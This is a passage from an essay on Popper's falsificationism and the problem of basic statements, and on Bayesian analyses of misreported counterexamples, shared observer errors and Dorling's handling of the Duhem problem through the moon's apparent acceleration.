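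He also allows an exception to the rule. Scientists may assume that an observation or measurement that nobody can repeat was due to error, even though this assumption does nothing for testability. Although observer error is an easy excuse, it does not protect the theory here, because a stray report would not have refuted it anyway. If other people can test the result, scientists must either accept it or reject it "in the light of counter-experiments". For example, someone who says that the warden cannot tell a swan from a goose should test him by showing him some of each.

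So Popper meets the standard he set for Neurath better than Neurath does. He restricts when scientists may discard an inconvenient observation, although he leaves them plenty of room to judge how many tests are enough.

### Lakatos and the three Poppers

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who worked with Popper in London, thought that people were arguing about different positions under Popper's name. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) calls them Popper₀ (dogmatic falsificationism), Popper₁ (naive methodological falsificationism) and Popper₂ (sophisticated methodological falsificationism).

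Popper thought that no basic statement can be proved by observation, not even "here is a glass of water". He therefore rejected dogmatic falsificationism, which holds that all theories are fallible but that observation can prove basic statements. For a dogmatic falsificationist, seeing a black swan proves that the theory "all swans are white" is false.

Lakatos has another argument against dogmatic falsificationism, which would work even if reports were infallible. He says that many respected theories rule out an event only if no other factor is influencing it. For example, Newton's theory can be used to predict Uranus's position only on the assumption that nothing unknown is pulling on the planet, and Adams and Le Verrier kept the theory by giving up that assumption.

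A naive methodological falsificationist knows that basic statements are fallible. He decides to accept some of them, takes the relevant background knowledge for granted and rejects the theory that conflicts with them. This is close to what Popper describes, but a wrong decision about a report may eliminate a true theory. Lakatos says in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the book version of his argument, that Popper had conflated this position with a more sophisticated one. He thinks the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, a critic of Popper, was right about the naive position but had not understood the sophisticated one.

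A sophisticated falsificationist does not reject a theory until there is a better one. The rival must account for what the old theory got right and predict something new, and some of the new predictions must succeed. Until then, scientists can record a conflicting observation as an anomaly and keep using the theory, so one mistaken report cannot eliminate a theory by itself. Lakatos went on to judge whole research programmes, which are sequences of theories with a common core, rather than single theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes the result as a "radical revision" of Popper's criterion for separating science from non-science.

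But the sophisticated falsificationist still needs reliable reports. He has to accept some basic statements to find out whether a rival theory's new predictions have succeeded, and these are as open to error as the ones that counted against the old theory. Waiting for a rival also seems unnecessary in simple cases. Someone who sees a flock of black swans on his pond knows enough to stop believing that all swans are white, even if he has no better theory.

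Popper was irritated by Lakatos's distinction between three Poppers. In *Realism and the Aim of Science* he says that these "ironic distinctions" arose because people had confused the two meanings of "falsifiable". But he agrees that scientists usually accept a falsification only when someone has proposed a better theory. He had already written, in a note added to the English edition of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that a falsifying experiment is usually designed to decide between two hypotheses.

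### Why not decide to accept the law?

A more basic objection concerns the decisions themselves. A reviewer in The Spectator (1959) wrote that, according to Popper, "we just decide to accept" basic statements, but added that Popper did not mean the decisions to be arbitrary. Popper wrote that "it is decisions which settle the fate of theories", and that to this extent he agreed with the conventionalists.

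Thornton (2007), in *Popper, Basic Statements and the Quine-Duhem Thesis*, asks why deciding that a singular statement is false, and inferring from this that a law is false, is any sounder than deciding directly to accept the law. If ornithologists may accept "there is a black swan on the north shore" by agreement, why can't they also accept "all swans are white" by agreement, without going to look?

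Popper answers that his decisions are about singular statements, whereas the conventionalist's are about universal ones. If the ornithologists decide in advance that all swans are white, they must treat every report of a black swan as a mistake or as a report about some other bird, so they can never find out that they are wrong. If they make decisions only about particular birds, the theory can still pass or fail, and they can reverse a decision about one bird without changing much else.

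Shearmur, in *Agassi's "Sensationalism" and Popper on the Empirical Basis*, also stresses that the agreement is tentative and that Popper was a realist. For a realist, whether there is a black swan on the lake does not depend on whether ornithologists agree that there is.

These points answer the charge that Popper made science arbitrary, but the critic can change the proposal so that the ornithologists accept "all swans are white" only after testing it thoroughly, and promise to reconsider if somebody finds a problem. Popper can hardly object, because this is how he thinks scientists should treat a well-corroborated theory. He also can't say that reports come first and laws depend on them, since scientists also use laws to test reports, as the wardens use what they know about detergent. The remaining difference is only one of degree. A report about one bird is usually much easier to test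 than a law about all birds, which is a good reason to stop testing at reports.

A bigger problem is whether Popper can say that tests give us reason to believe a basic statement. He denied that passing tests makes a universal theory more probable, and he objected when the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described him as holding that tests confirm a basic statement with some "degree of certainty". Suppose the wardens catch the bird, wash it and show it to an expert, and it is still a black swan. Most people would say they now have much better reason to think there is a black swan on the lake than when someone glimpsed it at dusk. If Popper can't say this, it is unclear why the tests entitle anyone to reject the theory. If he can, he needs to explain why tests can support a basic statement but not a universal theory.

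One defence holds that it is a mistake to demand justification. Andersson (2009) argues in *Critical rationalism and the principle of sufficient reason* that it is reasonable to claim that opinions are true when they have survived critical tests. The claim is a conjecture, so nobody has to justify it and Fries's trilemma does not arise. This removes the regress, but it doesn't explain why surviving tests should matter to someone who wants to know whether the swan is black.

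### Can an experience be a reason?

Some of Popper's followers thought he had separated observation too completely from the statements that scientists accept. Zahar (1989), in *John Watkins on the empirical basis and the corroboration of scientific theories*, reports that Popper "goes out of his way" to deny that perception has any epistemological bearing on basic statements, although it may cause people to accept them. This is odd, because thumping the table might also cause people to accept a statement about a lake, but we normally think that looking at the lake gives them a better reason to accept it.

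In the reissued paper *The Problem of the Empirical Basis* (2024), Zahar argues that falsificationism has a "necessary complement" in a phenomenological account of observation, which starts from how things appear to the observer. On such an account, the warden could begin with "I seem to see a black bird", which he is in an excellent position to judge, and treat "there is a black bird on the shore" as a hypothesis about why he seems to see one.

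This gives the warden's experience a proper role. But Popper could reply that nobody else can easily check how things appeared to the warden. And "there is a black bird on the shore" does not follow from "I seem to see a black bird", since the warden might be dreaming. Zahar therefore needs to explain how an appearance can support a hypothesis that goes beyond it, and Popper rejected that kind of support when he rejected induction.

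Musgrave (2009), in *Experience and perceptual belief*, defends Popper by distinguishing two meanings of "belief", the act of believing something and the content believed. He argues that an experience can be a reason for the act without being a reason for the content. So the warden's experience may make it reasonable for him to believe that there is a black swan, although it does not justify the statement that there is one. Musgrave thinks Popper's critics overlook this because they assume that any reason for believing something must be a reason for its being true.

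Musgrave's distinction explains how Popper could take experience seriously without treating it as proof. Whether it is enough depends on whether someone can have a good reason to believe a statement without having any reason to think it true. That would seem strange in ordinary life. If a warden said that his experience made it reasonable to believe there was a black swan but was no indication that there was one, we would probably ask what made the belief reasonable.

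Another suggestion is to judge the procedure instead of the individual belief. *Problem zdań bazowych jako test w sporze między internalizmem a eksternalizmem*, a paper by the Polish philosopher Adam Grobler, proposes an externalist reading of Popper's jury. Externalists hold that a belief can be justified by something the believer need not know about, such as the reliability of the process that produced it. On this reading, the test is whether the jury's procedure tends to produce true verdicts. This fits Popper's remark that the rules for juries exist mainly to help discover the truth. But Grobler doubts that Popper can count as an externalist, because Popper rejects the idea of justified belief altogether.

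The externalist reading seems to me the most promising of these repairs, because scientists can investigate how reliable a procedure is. For example, they can show a warden birds whose colour they already know and count his mistakes. Popper's rules about stray reports and reproducible effects make sense as ways of reducing such mistakes. But the rules do not depend on how often a warden is wrong, so they treat a report from one who is wrong once in a thousand times the same as a report from one who is wrong once in ten.

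### Does Popper have to become a holist?

Thornton concludes that Popper cannot consistently keep his account of basic statements and also resist holism. If Popper keeps the account, Thornton argues, he must accept a pragmatic holism like that of Quine or Lakatos, in which a conflict with experience counts against a whole system and scientists choose what to revise.

Thornton argues, in part, that Popper sometimes denies that falsification can be conclusive and sometimes implies that it can. The evidence that Popper implies it can is weak. Thornton quotes phrases such as "Every time we succeed in falsifying a theory", but a person can falsify a theory, in Popper's sense, without proving conclusively that it is false. Thornton argues more convincingly that falsificationism owes much of its appeal to the impression that a refutation can be final, an impression that Popper's account of basic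 statements does not support.

Popper had already accepted much of holism. He wrote in *Realism and the Aim of Science* that scientists can falsify only systems of theories and that blaming a particular statement in the system is "always highly uncertain". So he can accept the first horn of the dilemma if "holism" means only this. He cannot accept that one revision is as good as another, but Thornton's argument does not show that he must. The wardens may be wrong about the swan and can still have better reason to doubt their eyesight than to doubt arithmetic.

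Popper suggested several ways of deciding which assumption to blame for a failed prediction. Scientists can vary the background assumptions between tests, so that a mistake in one of them is less likely to affect every result. They can also consider which assumption is new. Suppose a theory has passed many tests and somebody proposes a deeper hypothesis to explain it. If a prediction that only the new hypothesis makes then fails, scientists can reject that hypothesis and keep the old theory. Popper admitted that such methods may still lead to a "miscarriage of justice", in which scientists reject a hypothesis that was not at fault.

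Rowbottom (2010) extends this idea in *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses*, arguing that scientists can measure the corroboration of auxiliary assumptions as well as theories, and use this to decide what to do after a failed prediction. He thinks falsificationists are no worse off than Bayesians in this respect. If the warden has correctly identified fifty test birds, the assumption that he is reliable is well corroborated, and his colleagues should hesitate to blame it for the failed prediction. If he has never had his eyes tested, they might check his eyesight first.

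In a later book, Rowbottom also argues that the most important questions about scientific method concern groups, not individuals, and that science needs some dogmatism as well as criticism. This makes Popper's agreements about basic statements easier to accept. One ornithologist can defend the old theory and look for faults in the report while another accepts the report and looks for more black swans. They can disagree about the report as long as each takes notice of what the other finds.

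Rowbottom's proposal works best when one assumption has passed serious tests and another has hardly faced any. It is harder to apply when both have a good record. The warden may have identified fifty test birds correctly, while the theory that all swans are white has survived ten thousand sightings. The theory has passed more tests, but those two totals don't show that the warden is wrong. Whether he is depends on how often a warden with his record mistakes a white swan for a black one, and on how plausible it was beforehand that the lake had a black swan.

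## What does Bayes' theorem do with a counterexample that may be misreported?

To calculate how much a report of a black swan should lower the probability that all swans are white, a Bayesian needs to know how probable such a report is if the theory is true and how probable it is if the theory is false. Popper's rules about stray reports and reproducible effects use neither probability.

The evidence here is the warden's written report of the swan. His colleagues can allow for the chance that he was wrong by conditionalising on that report instead of on the swan itself.

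### How much can one report do?

Write T for the theory, R for the report and e for P(R | T), the probability that the warden reports a black swan although all swans are white. The odds form of Bayes' theorem becomes

new odds of T = old odds of T × e / P(R | not-T).

Since P(R | not-T) is at most 1, the fraction is at least e, so a single report cannot reduce the theory's odds below e times their old value. If wardens make this mistake once in a hundred times, one report can cut the odds by at most a factor of 100.

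As e approaches zero, the new odds do too, provided P(R | not-T) does not also approach zero. If e were exactly zero, nobody could report a black swan if all swans were white. The report would then entail that the theory is false, and modus tollens would apply again.

Suppose the theory starts with a probability of 0.9, so its odds are 9. The warden reports a black swan with probability 0.01 if the theory is true and 0.9 if it is false. His report multiplies the odds by 0.01/0.9, or 1/90, which brings them to 0.1 and the probability to about 0.09. Suppose a second warden also reports a black swan, and the reports are independent in the sense that, given the truth or falsity of the theory, one doesn't change the probability of the other. The odds then fall by another factor of 90, and the theory's probability is about 0.001. Its probability can still rise if somebody finds out that the bird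 was a goose.

It takes more contrary reports to overturn a theory with a better record. If the theory's prior probability is 0.9999, one report lowers it to 0.99, two to 0.55 and three to 0.01. So a Bayesian can agree with Popper that a few stray reports do not refute a well-tested theory, and can also calculate how many would.

The value of 0.9 for P(R | not-T) is high, because it assumes that if black swans exist, this lake probably has one. Suppose instead that black swans, if they exist, live on only one lake in a hundred. Then about half the reports of black swans on this lake would be mistakes even if the theory were false, and one report would lower the theory's probability only from 0.9 to 0.83. The factor e limits how far a report can lower that probability, and most reports lower it by less than the limit.

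An imaginary dialogue in Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues* shows how to include possible errors in a prediction. Galileo predicts that a ball will take just over three seconds to fall from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, so a watch that displays whole seconds should show 3. He gives this reading a probability of 90 per cent but reserves just under 1 per cent for the watch breaking and showing 1 or 0. Aristotle expects anything up to five seconds and gives each reading 20 per cent. A reading of 1 would therefore cut the odds of Galileo's theory against Aristotle's about twentyfold. Galileo says that a broken watch would mean a defeat but not "a final refutation", because they could get another watch. If he had given a broken watch no probability, a single wrong reading could have ruled out his theory permanently.

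Possible error also limits how strongly evidence can support a hypothesis. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), a paper on probability in criminal investigations, compares one piece of evidence that would multiply the odds by ten billion with ten independent pieces that would each multiply them by ten. If the testimony is certainly true, the one piece is as strong as the ten together. But suppose each piece comes from a different witness, who would assert it falsely one time in a thousand. The single strong piece then multiplies the odds by no more than a thousand, while the ten weak ones still multiply them by about nine billion, provided the ten witnesses make their mistakes independently.

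### What if both wardens saw a sooty bird?

Suppose that half of each warden's 1 per cent risk of a false report comes from soot. On one day in 200, smoke from a nearby chimney blackens the white swans, and every warden who looks at the lake reports a black swan. The other half of the risk is independent for each warden.

If all swans are white, the probability that two wardens both report a black swan is now just over 0.005, compared with 0.0001 when their errors were independent. If the theory is false, the probability of two such reports is still about 0.81. Two reports therefore bring the odds on the theory to 9 × 0.005/0.81, or 0.056, so the second report lowers the theory's probability only from 0.09 to about 0.05.

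Asking more wardens makes matters worse. The table gives the probability that all swans are white when every warden asked reports a black one, assuming soot is equally likely whether or not the theory is true.

| Wardens, all reporting a black swan | Errors independent | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.06 |
| 10 | less than 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.11 |
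| 50 | less than 10⁻⁹⁰ | 0.82 |

The surprising last figure arises because fifty wardens would rarely all report a real black swan. Each misses one about one time in ten, so all fifty would report it only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Soot is just as likely, and it would fool all fifty. Since a sooty bird has no bearing on whether all swans are white, the theory's probability rises back towards its prior. If 49 wardens had reported a black swan and one had missed it, soot could not be the explanation, and the theory would be practically refuted.

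Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police identity parades. They used experimental estimates that a witness picks out a guilty suspect about 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent. They then supposed that 1 per cent of parades are biased, for example because the suspect stands out, and that each witness in a biased parade has a 90 per cent chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks below 95 per cent after three unanimous witnesses, then falls as more witnesses agree. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

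They use this to defend a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all the judges (23 in most capital cases) found him guilty. The Talmud's own reason is that the court must delay sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. A statistician could also support the rule, since 23 people rarely agree about a difficult case unless something has influenced them all.

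Unanimity is suspicious only if honest observers would often disagree. When they would not, a shared error still limits how far repetition can reduce the risk of being wrong. Gunn and colleagues give the example of the Rabin–Miller test, which computers use to check whether a large number is prime. A prime always passes, and a number that isn't prime passes each round with a probability of at most 1/4, so the risk of accepting it after k rounds should be at most 4⁻ᵏ. But a stray memory error can alter the program so that every number passes. They estimate the probability of such an error at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month. After about 21 rounds this is the larger risk, and further rounds achieve almost nothing, while error-correcting memory helps much more.

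The possibility of soot keeps the probability that all swans are white above a floor, however many wardens report a black one. Washing the bird can bring the probability below that floor. Suppose that soot survives a wash one time in a hundred. If two wardens report a black swan and the bird is still black after a wash, the probability that all swans are white falls from 0.05 to below 0.001.

### Can repeating a measurement be better than varying it?

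The swan calculation assumes a known error rate, but scientists are often unsure whether an instrument works at all. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) treat the instrument's reliability as another hypothesis, which the instrument's reports can make more or less probable.

Suppose the hypothesis is that black swans are nesting on the north shore, and an automatic camera checks whether there is a black bird on the nest at dawn. The hypothesis has a prior probability h. There is a black bird on the nest with probability p if the hypothesis is true and with a lower probability q if it is false. The camera works with probability r, and if it works, it is always right. If it doesn't work, it is a randomiser, which reports a black bird with probability a whatever is on the nest. After one report of a black bird, the probability of the hypothesis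 is

h × [pr + a(1 − r)] / {[hp + (1 − h)q] × r + a(1 − r)}.

One of their examples has h = 0.5, p = 0.9, q = 0.1, and both r and a equal to 0.2. The first report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.65. If a second report about the same bird also says it is black, the probability rises to 0.80 when the report comes from the same camera, but only to 0.77 when it comes from another of the same quality. Most people would nevertheless choose the other camera, since varied evidence seems better than repetition.

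The reason is that a broken camera would report a black bird only one time in five, so it would do so twice running only one time in 25. Two such reports from one camera therefore raise the probability that it works from 0.2 to 0.76. With one report from each of two cameras, the probability that at least one works is only 0.67. In general, a second camera is better when 2(1 − a)(1 − r) is less than 1. This holds if each camera was already likely to work, or if a broken one would usually report a black bird anyway.

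They also found that a second favourable report can lower the probability of a hypothesis. This can happen when the same instrument checks two different consequences of the hypothesis, such as a black bird on the nest and black feathers on the shore. Two favourable reports mainly suggest that the instrument is broken if it was probably broken to begin with, broken instruments usually give favourable reports, and neither consequence is very likely even if the hypothesis is true.

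We can also calibrate the instrument on cases where we already know the answer. Suppose we show the camera two birds known to be black and it identifies both correctly. In the numerical example, the probability that it works rises from 0.2 to 0.86, and a single report from the nest then brings the probability of the hypothesis to 0.88. So one report from a tested camera is better than two from an untested one. But Bovens and Hartmann show that if we calibrate an instrument against another doubtful one and both give the same implausible readings, we may end up trusting the first one less.

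The surprising result about one camera and two depends on the assumption that a broken instrument reports at random. François Claveau challenges this assumption in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) by supposing that an unreliable source is biased and always errs in the same direction. A second report from the same camera about the same bird then adds no evidence, because a camera biased towards black would report black again. With the same numbers as before, the probability of the hypothesis stays at 0.65 with one camera and rises to 0.77 with two.

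The right model depends on the kind of fault. Random electrical noise in a camera is more like a randomiser, while soot on a swan or dirt on a lens is more like a systematic bias. Repeating an observation with the same instrument can mislead when the fault is systematic, so the usual preference for separate instruments is sound in those cases.

It has exceptions, however. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, keep the assumption of systematic bias but let the source report on different consequences of a hypothesis. In one example, the source is 75 per cent likely to be reliable, and each consequence has a probability of 33 per cent if the hypothesis is true and 1 per cent if it is false. One favourable report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. A second favourable report from the same source, about a different consequence, lowers it to 0.67, because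 bias is now a more likely explanation than two improbable consequences both holding. Repeating the check on the original consequence would have left the probability at 0.79.

They also argue that making sources slightly more independent can weaken the support they give, although complete independence is always better than none. Landes (2021), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replies that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent and that a better measure removes the problem. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, found different exceptions in a model where biased studies still respond to the truth to some extent. In this model, repeating a study is better if a favourable report from a biased study would be stronger evidence than one from an unbiased study. This is possible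 if the biased study never misses a real effect and seldom reports a false one, but people usually worry about other kinds of bias.

Claveau and Grenier conclude that the preference for varied evidence is a rule of thumb. That seems right, since varied evidence did better over most of the range they examined. But anyone who relies on the rule should first consider how the instruments are likely to fail.

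### Why doesn't an enormous score prove telepathy?

The physicist E. T. Jaynes applied the same reasoning to a report of telepathy in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section in chapter 5 of his book *Probability Theory*. According to a book published in 1954, Gloria Stewart tried to identify 37,100 cards by telepathy, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time by guessing. Guessing should have given her about 7,420 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 77. She reportedly got 9,410, or 25.4 per cent, which is 25.8 standard deviations above the expected number.

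The data are about 10¹³⁶ times as probable if she has a 25.4 per cent success rate as if she is guessing. If chance and telepathy are the only possibilities, even someone who began with Jaynes's own probability of one in ten billion for telepathy would end up practically certain of it.

But the evidence is a report that she scored 9,410, and such a report could have other causes. Somebody may have recorded results wrongly or left out her bad days. She may have cheated with a small mirror, or the experimenters may have invented the figures. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", including the innocent ones, and assumes they could produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy could.

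Suppose the prior probability of deception is one in a thousand. The data rule out chance but don't change the ratio of deception to telepathy. The probability of deception therefore rises from one in a thousand to near certainty. The probability of telepathy rises by a factor of a thousand, from one in ten billion to only one in ten million. This is the largest increase possible when misleading reports of this kind have a probability of one in a thousand. Another 37,100 guesses under the same conditions would hardly help, because a cheat could produce the same result again.

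Jaynes concludes that this kind of experiment could never convince him, and that believers in telepathy should work on ruling out deception instead of collecting higher scores. He admits that reasonable people can wrongly reject true reports by reasoning this way. In the eighteenth century, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky. They changed their minds after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that Biot and other French scientists could study. Jaynes also had trouble persuading colleagues that a method he had worked on with a student was far better than the standard one at finding frequencies in data. His colleagues accepted this after he and the student gave away the computer programs, so that anyone could try the method on their own data.

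A sceptic could abuse this argument by raising the probability of deception whenever a result is unwelcome. Bayes' theorem does not prevent that, since it works with whatever priors people supply. But a sceptic who thinks that one report in ten is fraudulent has to apply the same figure to similar reports that he likes. Researchers can also investigate the figure, for example by auditing old records or trying to cheat in the same laboratory. The New York Review of Books describes how C. E. M. Hansel, a critic of telepathy research, tried to cheat at Duke University. He left the room where he was supposed to be guessing cards, stood on a chair and peeked through a crack over the researcher's door. He got 22 out of 25 right. This shows that cheating was possible, but Hansel did not say that the original subject had cheated this way.

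### Results that are too good to be true

In Mrs Stewart's case, telepathy and deception predict the score equally well, but they would not predict a perfect score equally well. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, imagines that a subject in one of the best telepathy laboratories guesses a thousand playing cards without a mistake. He thinks this would discredit the defenders of telepathy.

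He argues that defenders of telepathy describe it as delicate and easily disturbed, so they should expect a perfect score only under ideal psychological conditions, which are extremely rare. They also say that the best laboratories make cheating impossible. If they are wrong about all this, cheating is possible, and a cheat could easily get every card right. Suppose a perfect score has a probability of one in a million if the defenders are right and one in a thousand if they are wrong. The score then cuts the odds of their claims by a factor of a thousand, although it looks like the best evidence for telepathy ever produced.

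This works because Dorling counts the security of the laboratory among the defenders' claims. Someone could accept that the subject had cheated, give up the claim about security and go on believing in telepathy about as much as before. Dorling says that this outcome is more common, and that a result which is too good to be true usually casts doubt only on the result itself. His example is the book behind the James Dean film *Rebel Without a Cause*, which is presented as a transcript of a convict's sessions with a therapist. Everything in it fits Freud's theory so neatly that Dorling stopped believing it was genuine. But a writer could have invented such a case whether or not Freud was right, so the book did not change the probability of Freud's theory.

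An observation can be doubtful even when nobody suspects fraud. The physicist Robert Dicke favoured a rival to general relativity that predicted an extra advance of Mercury's orbit of about 38 seconds of arc per century, compared with Einstein's 43. The astronomers' figure matched Einstein's, but Dicke argued that it depended on many other uncertain quantities and that later corrections would probably lower it by several seconds. If he was right about the corrections, people should have expected an uncorrected figure of 43 on his theory too, so the agreement with general relativity was only weak evidence against his theory. Physicists later gave up Dicke's theory because of laser measurements of the distance to the moon, but Dorling thinks that his reasoning about Mercury, which depended on how much he trusted the astronomers' figure, was sound.

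## How do Bayesians divide the blame between a theory and its auxiliary assumptions?

Like Dicke, anyone whose prediction fails can doubt something besides the theory, so a Bayesian has to calculate how much to blame each assumption. Dorling published a method for this in 1979 and simplified it in the 1982 paper that discusses Dicke.

In his notation, H is the auxiliary assumption, which may be about the object (A in Duhem's problem) or the report (I). The theory T and H together entail that the evidence E will not occur, but E occurs.

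E therefore rules out one of their four combinations. The Bayesian multiplies the prior probability of each combination by the probability of E if that combination holds, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

To find the prior of each combination, Dorling assumes that T and H start out independent, which means that P(T and H) = P(T) × P(H). Someone who became certain of the theory would then be no more and no less confident of the auxiliary than before. The odds form of Bayes' theorem needs two likelihoods, and independence lets us write them as

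P(E | T) = P(E | T and not-H) × P(not-H)

P(E | not-T) = P(E | not-T and H) × P(H) + P(E | not-T and not-H) × P(not-H).

The line for T has only one term because E cannot occur if T and H are both true.

### The moon that seemed to speed up

Dorling's main example is the moon, which seemed to be speeding up slightly over the centuries. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this. In the nineteenth century Adams, one of the two astronomers who had predicted Neptune, found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. With the mistake corrected, the theory no longer accounted for the observed acceleration.

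Dorling calls this an "almost perfect controlled experiment", because the same observations first agreed with the theory and then conflicted with it. He says scientists treated the agreement as a great triumph but the conflict as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and blamed an assumption about the earth.

Astronomers used the earth's rotation as their clock. If the tides slow the rotation, the days get longer and the moon travels further each day, so it seems to speed up. Permanent winds, the growth of mountains and changes in the upper atmosphere might also affect the rotation. H is the assumption that all these influences together are too small to matter. Dorling takes this to mean that they change the moon's apparent acceleration by no more than about 10 per cent.

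He supposes that a typical scientist of the time gave the relevant part of Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and H a probability of 0.6. He then needs the probability of the observed acceleration under each combination of the theory and H, true or false, that E does not rule out.

If H is false, some poorly understood influence is disturbing the earth's rotation. Nobody could predict its size, so Dorling gives it a 1 in 20 chance of producing an acceleration in the right direction and within 10 per cent of the observed amount. He uses this figure whether T is true or false.

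If T is false and H is true, a rival theory of gravity has to explain the acceleration. Dorling estimates that scientists gave 1/50 of their belief in rival theories to ones that would predict such an effect. Such a theory would have a 1 in 20 chance of predicting the right amount, so the probability of E is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1/1,000.

| Combination | Prior | Probability of E | Product | Posterior |
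|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, H true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, H false | 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| T false, H true | 0.06 | 1/1,000 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| T false, H false | 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

The probability of Newton's theory therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while the probability that the tides and other influences are negligible falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

The probability of Newton's theory barely falls because the evidence makes it almost certain that H is false, and if H is false, the acceleration is equally probable whether or not Newton's theory is true. In that case, the evidence gives no reason to change one's mind about the theory. With Dorling's assumptions, the new probability of T is always its old probability times the new probability that H is false, which here is 0.9 × 0.997.

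We can use the same table to work out what would have happened if Laplace had been right. T and H would then have entailed the observed acceleration, so the probability of E in the top row changes from 0 to 1. Critical Rationalism's *The Duhem Problem*, a thesis chapter on Dorling and other Bayesians, reports that in Dorling's calculation for this case the probability of T rises to 0.996 and that of H to 0.964. Success would have raised the odds of Newton's theory about thirtyfold, whereas the actual failure reduced them by only 3 per cent.

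On these figures, it would take about 115 failures of this kind to cancel one success, if each involved a different auxiliary assumption with a probability of 0.6. In practice, a scientist who had blamed a hundred auxiliaries in a row would probably stop giving the next one a probability of 0.6. Lakatos had said that scientists reasonably pay more attention to a research programme's successes than to its failures, and Dorling's arithmetic gives a reason for this. But Dorling meant to criticise Lakatos and others for being too relaxed about refutations. He thought scientists could dismiss a refutation only if the theory was already much more likely to be true than false and no plausible rival could easily explain the result.

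### Which number does the work?

At first, Dorling thought his result depended on the precision of astronomical predictions and on the theory being more probable than the auxiliary assumption. By 1982 he had decided that neither mattered much.

The precision drops out of the calculation. The figure of 1/20 occurs in every product in the table that isn't zero, so replacing it with 1/10 or 1/2 changes all of them in the same proportion and leaves the posteriors alone. Only the 1/50 remains. If we call that share s, the likelihoods reduce to two short formulas:

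new odds of T = old odds of T / (1 + s × old odds of H)

new odds of H = old odds of H × s × P(not-T).

The odds of T fall from 9 to 9/1.03, or 8.74. The odds of H fall from 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, to 1.5 × 1/50 × 0.1, or 0.003.

Precision does matter when a prediction succeeds. If the chance of matching the observed acceleration by luck had been 1/2 instead of 1/20, success would have raised the probability of Newton's theory only to 0.97.

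Dorling also varied the priors. The table adds calculations for larger values of s. Each cell gives the new probability of T, then that of H.

| Priors of T and H | s = 1/50 | s = 1/5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.90, 0.003 | 0.87, 0.03 | 0.78, 0.13 |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 0.75, 0.17 | 0.30, 0.66 | 0.08, 0.91 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.56, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.42 | 0.13, 0.78 |

In the bottom row, a scientist gives Newton's theory a probability of only 0.6 but is 90 per cent sure that the tides are negligible. Dorling thinks that some scientists of the time may have had roughly these opinions. When the two together conflict with the evidence and s is 1/50, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the assumption about the tides falls to 0.067. This is the most surprising row, because most people would expect the theory to fall further.

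If s is 1, the same scientist should blame Newton's theory. The two hypotheses are equally probable when s is 1/6. So the answer depends on both the priors of T and H and how easily somebody could explain the evidence by giving up the theory and keeping the auxiliary.

In the middle row, the odds drop from 9:1 to 3:1, although the fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.75 looks small. Dorling warns that probabilities near 1 can hide a large change. If the probability that a theory is false triples from 0.05 to 0.15, the theory still has a probability of 0.85 and may seem hardly affected.

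Much depends on the 1/50, which Dorling defends by pointing out that most rivals to Newton's theory also made the force between two bodies depend only on the distance between them. The equations of such a theory work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so they give no reason to expect the moon to speed up in the long run. Some rivals did predict an acceleration, for example because gravity took time to travel. But Laplace had shown that an appealing group of these would predict far too large an acceleration unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light.

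The 1/50 is a share of a scientist's belief, not a count of theories, and it has to cover theories that nobody has thought of. Dorling considers it generous, and the physics he describes makes a small number plausible. But Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that such a calculation does not show whether the scientist's probabilities are warranted.

### What if the theory and the auxiliary are not independent?

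Dorling says the independence assumption isn't crucial and mainly keeps the formulas simple. The assumption seems reasonable in the moon example, since we can infer little from a law of gravity about how much the tides slow the earth.

But suppose that people who accepted Newton's theory were much more inclined than others to think the tides negligible, so that H has a probability of 0.65 if T is true and 0.15 if T is false. The overall probability of H is still 0.6, but the same evidence now lowers the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.79, rather than to 0.897. The evidence again makes it almost certain that H is false, but the falsity of H is now a reason to doubt T as well.

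A theory and an auxiliary assumption are clearly not independent when the auxiliary comes from the theory under test and is used to explain away a failed prediction. Dorling mentions Freud, who blamed repression when people's memories did not fit his interpretation of a dream. How likely people are to repress such memories depends partly on whether Freud's theory is true. Dorling suggests restating the auxiliary in terms of conditions that can be specified without the theory, such as the circumstances in which the theory predicts repression.

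Even if T and H start out independent, the failed prediction makes them dependent, because the probability that both are true is now zero, although each still has some probability of being true. The short formulas assume independence, so a Bayesian can't put the new probabilities into them to add the result of another experiment. They have to calculate the effect of all the evidence together from the original priors, or keep track of the probabilities of all four combinations of T and H being true or false.

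### When does the theory take the blame?

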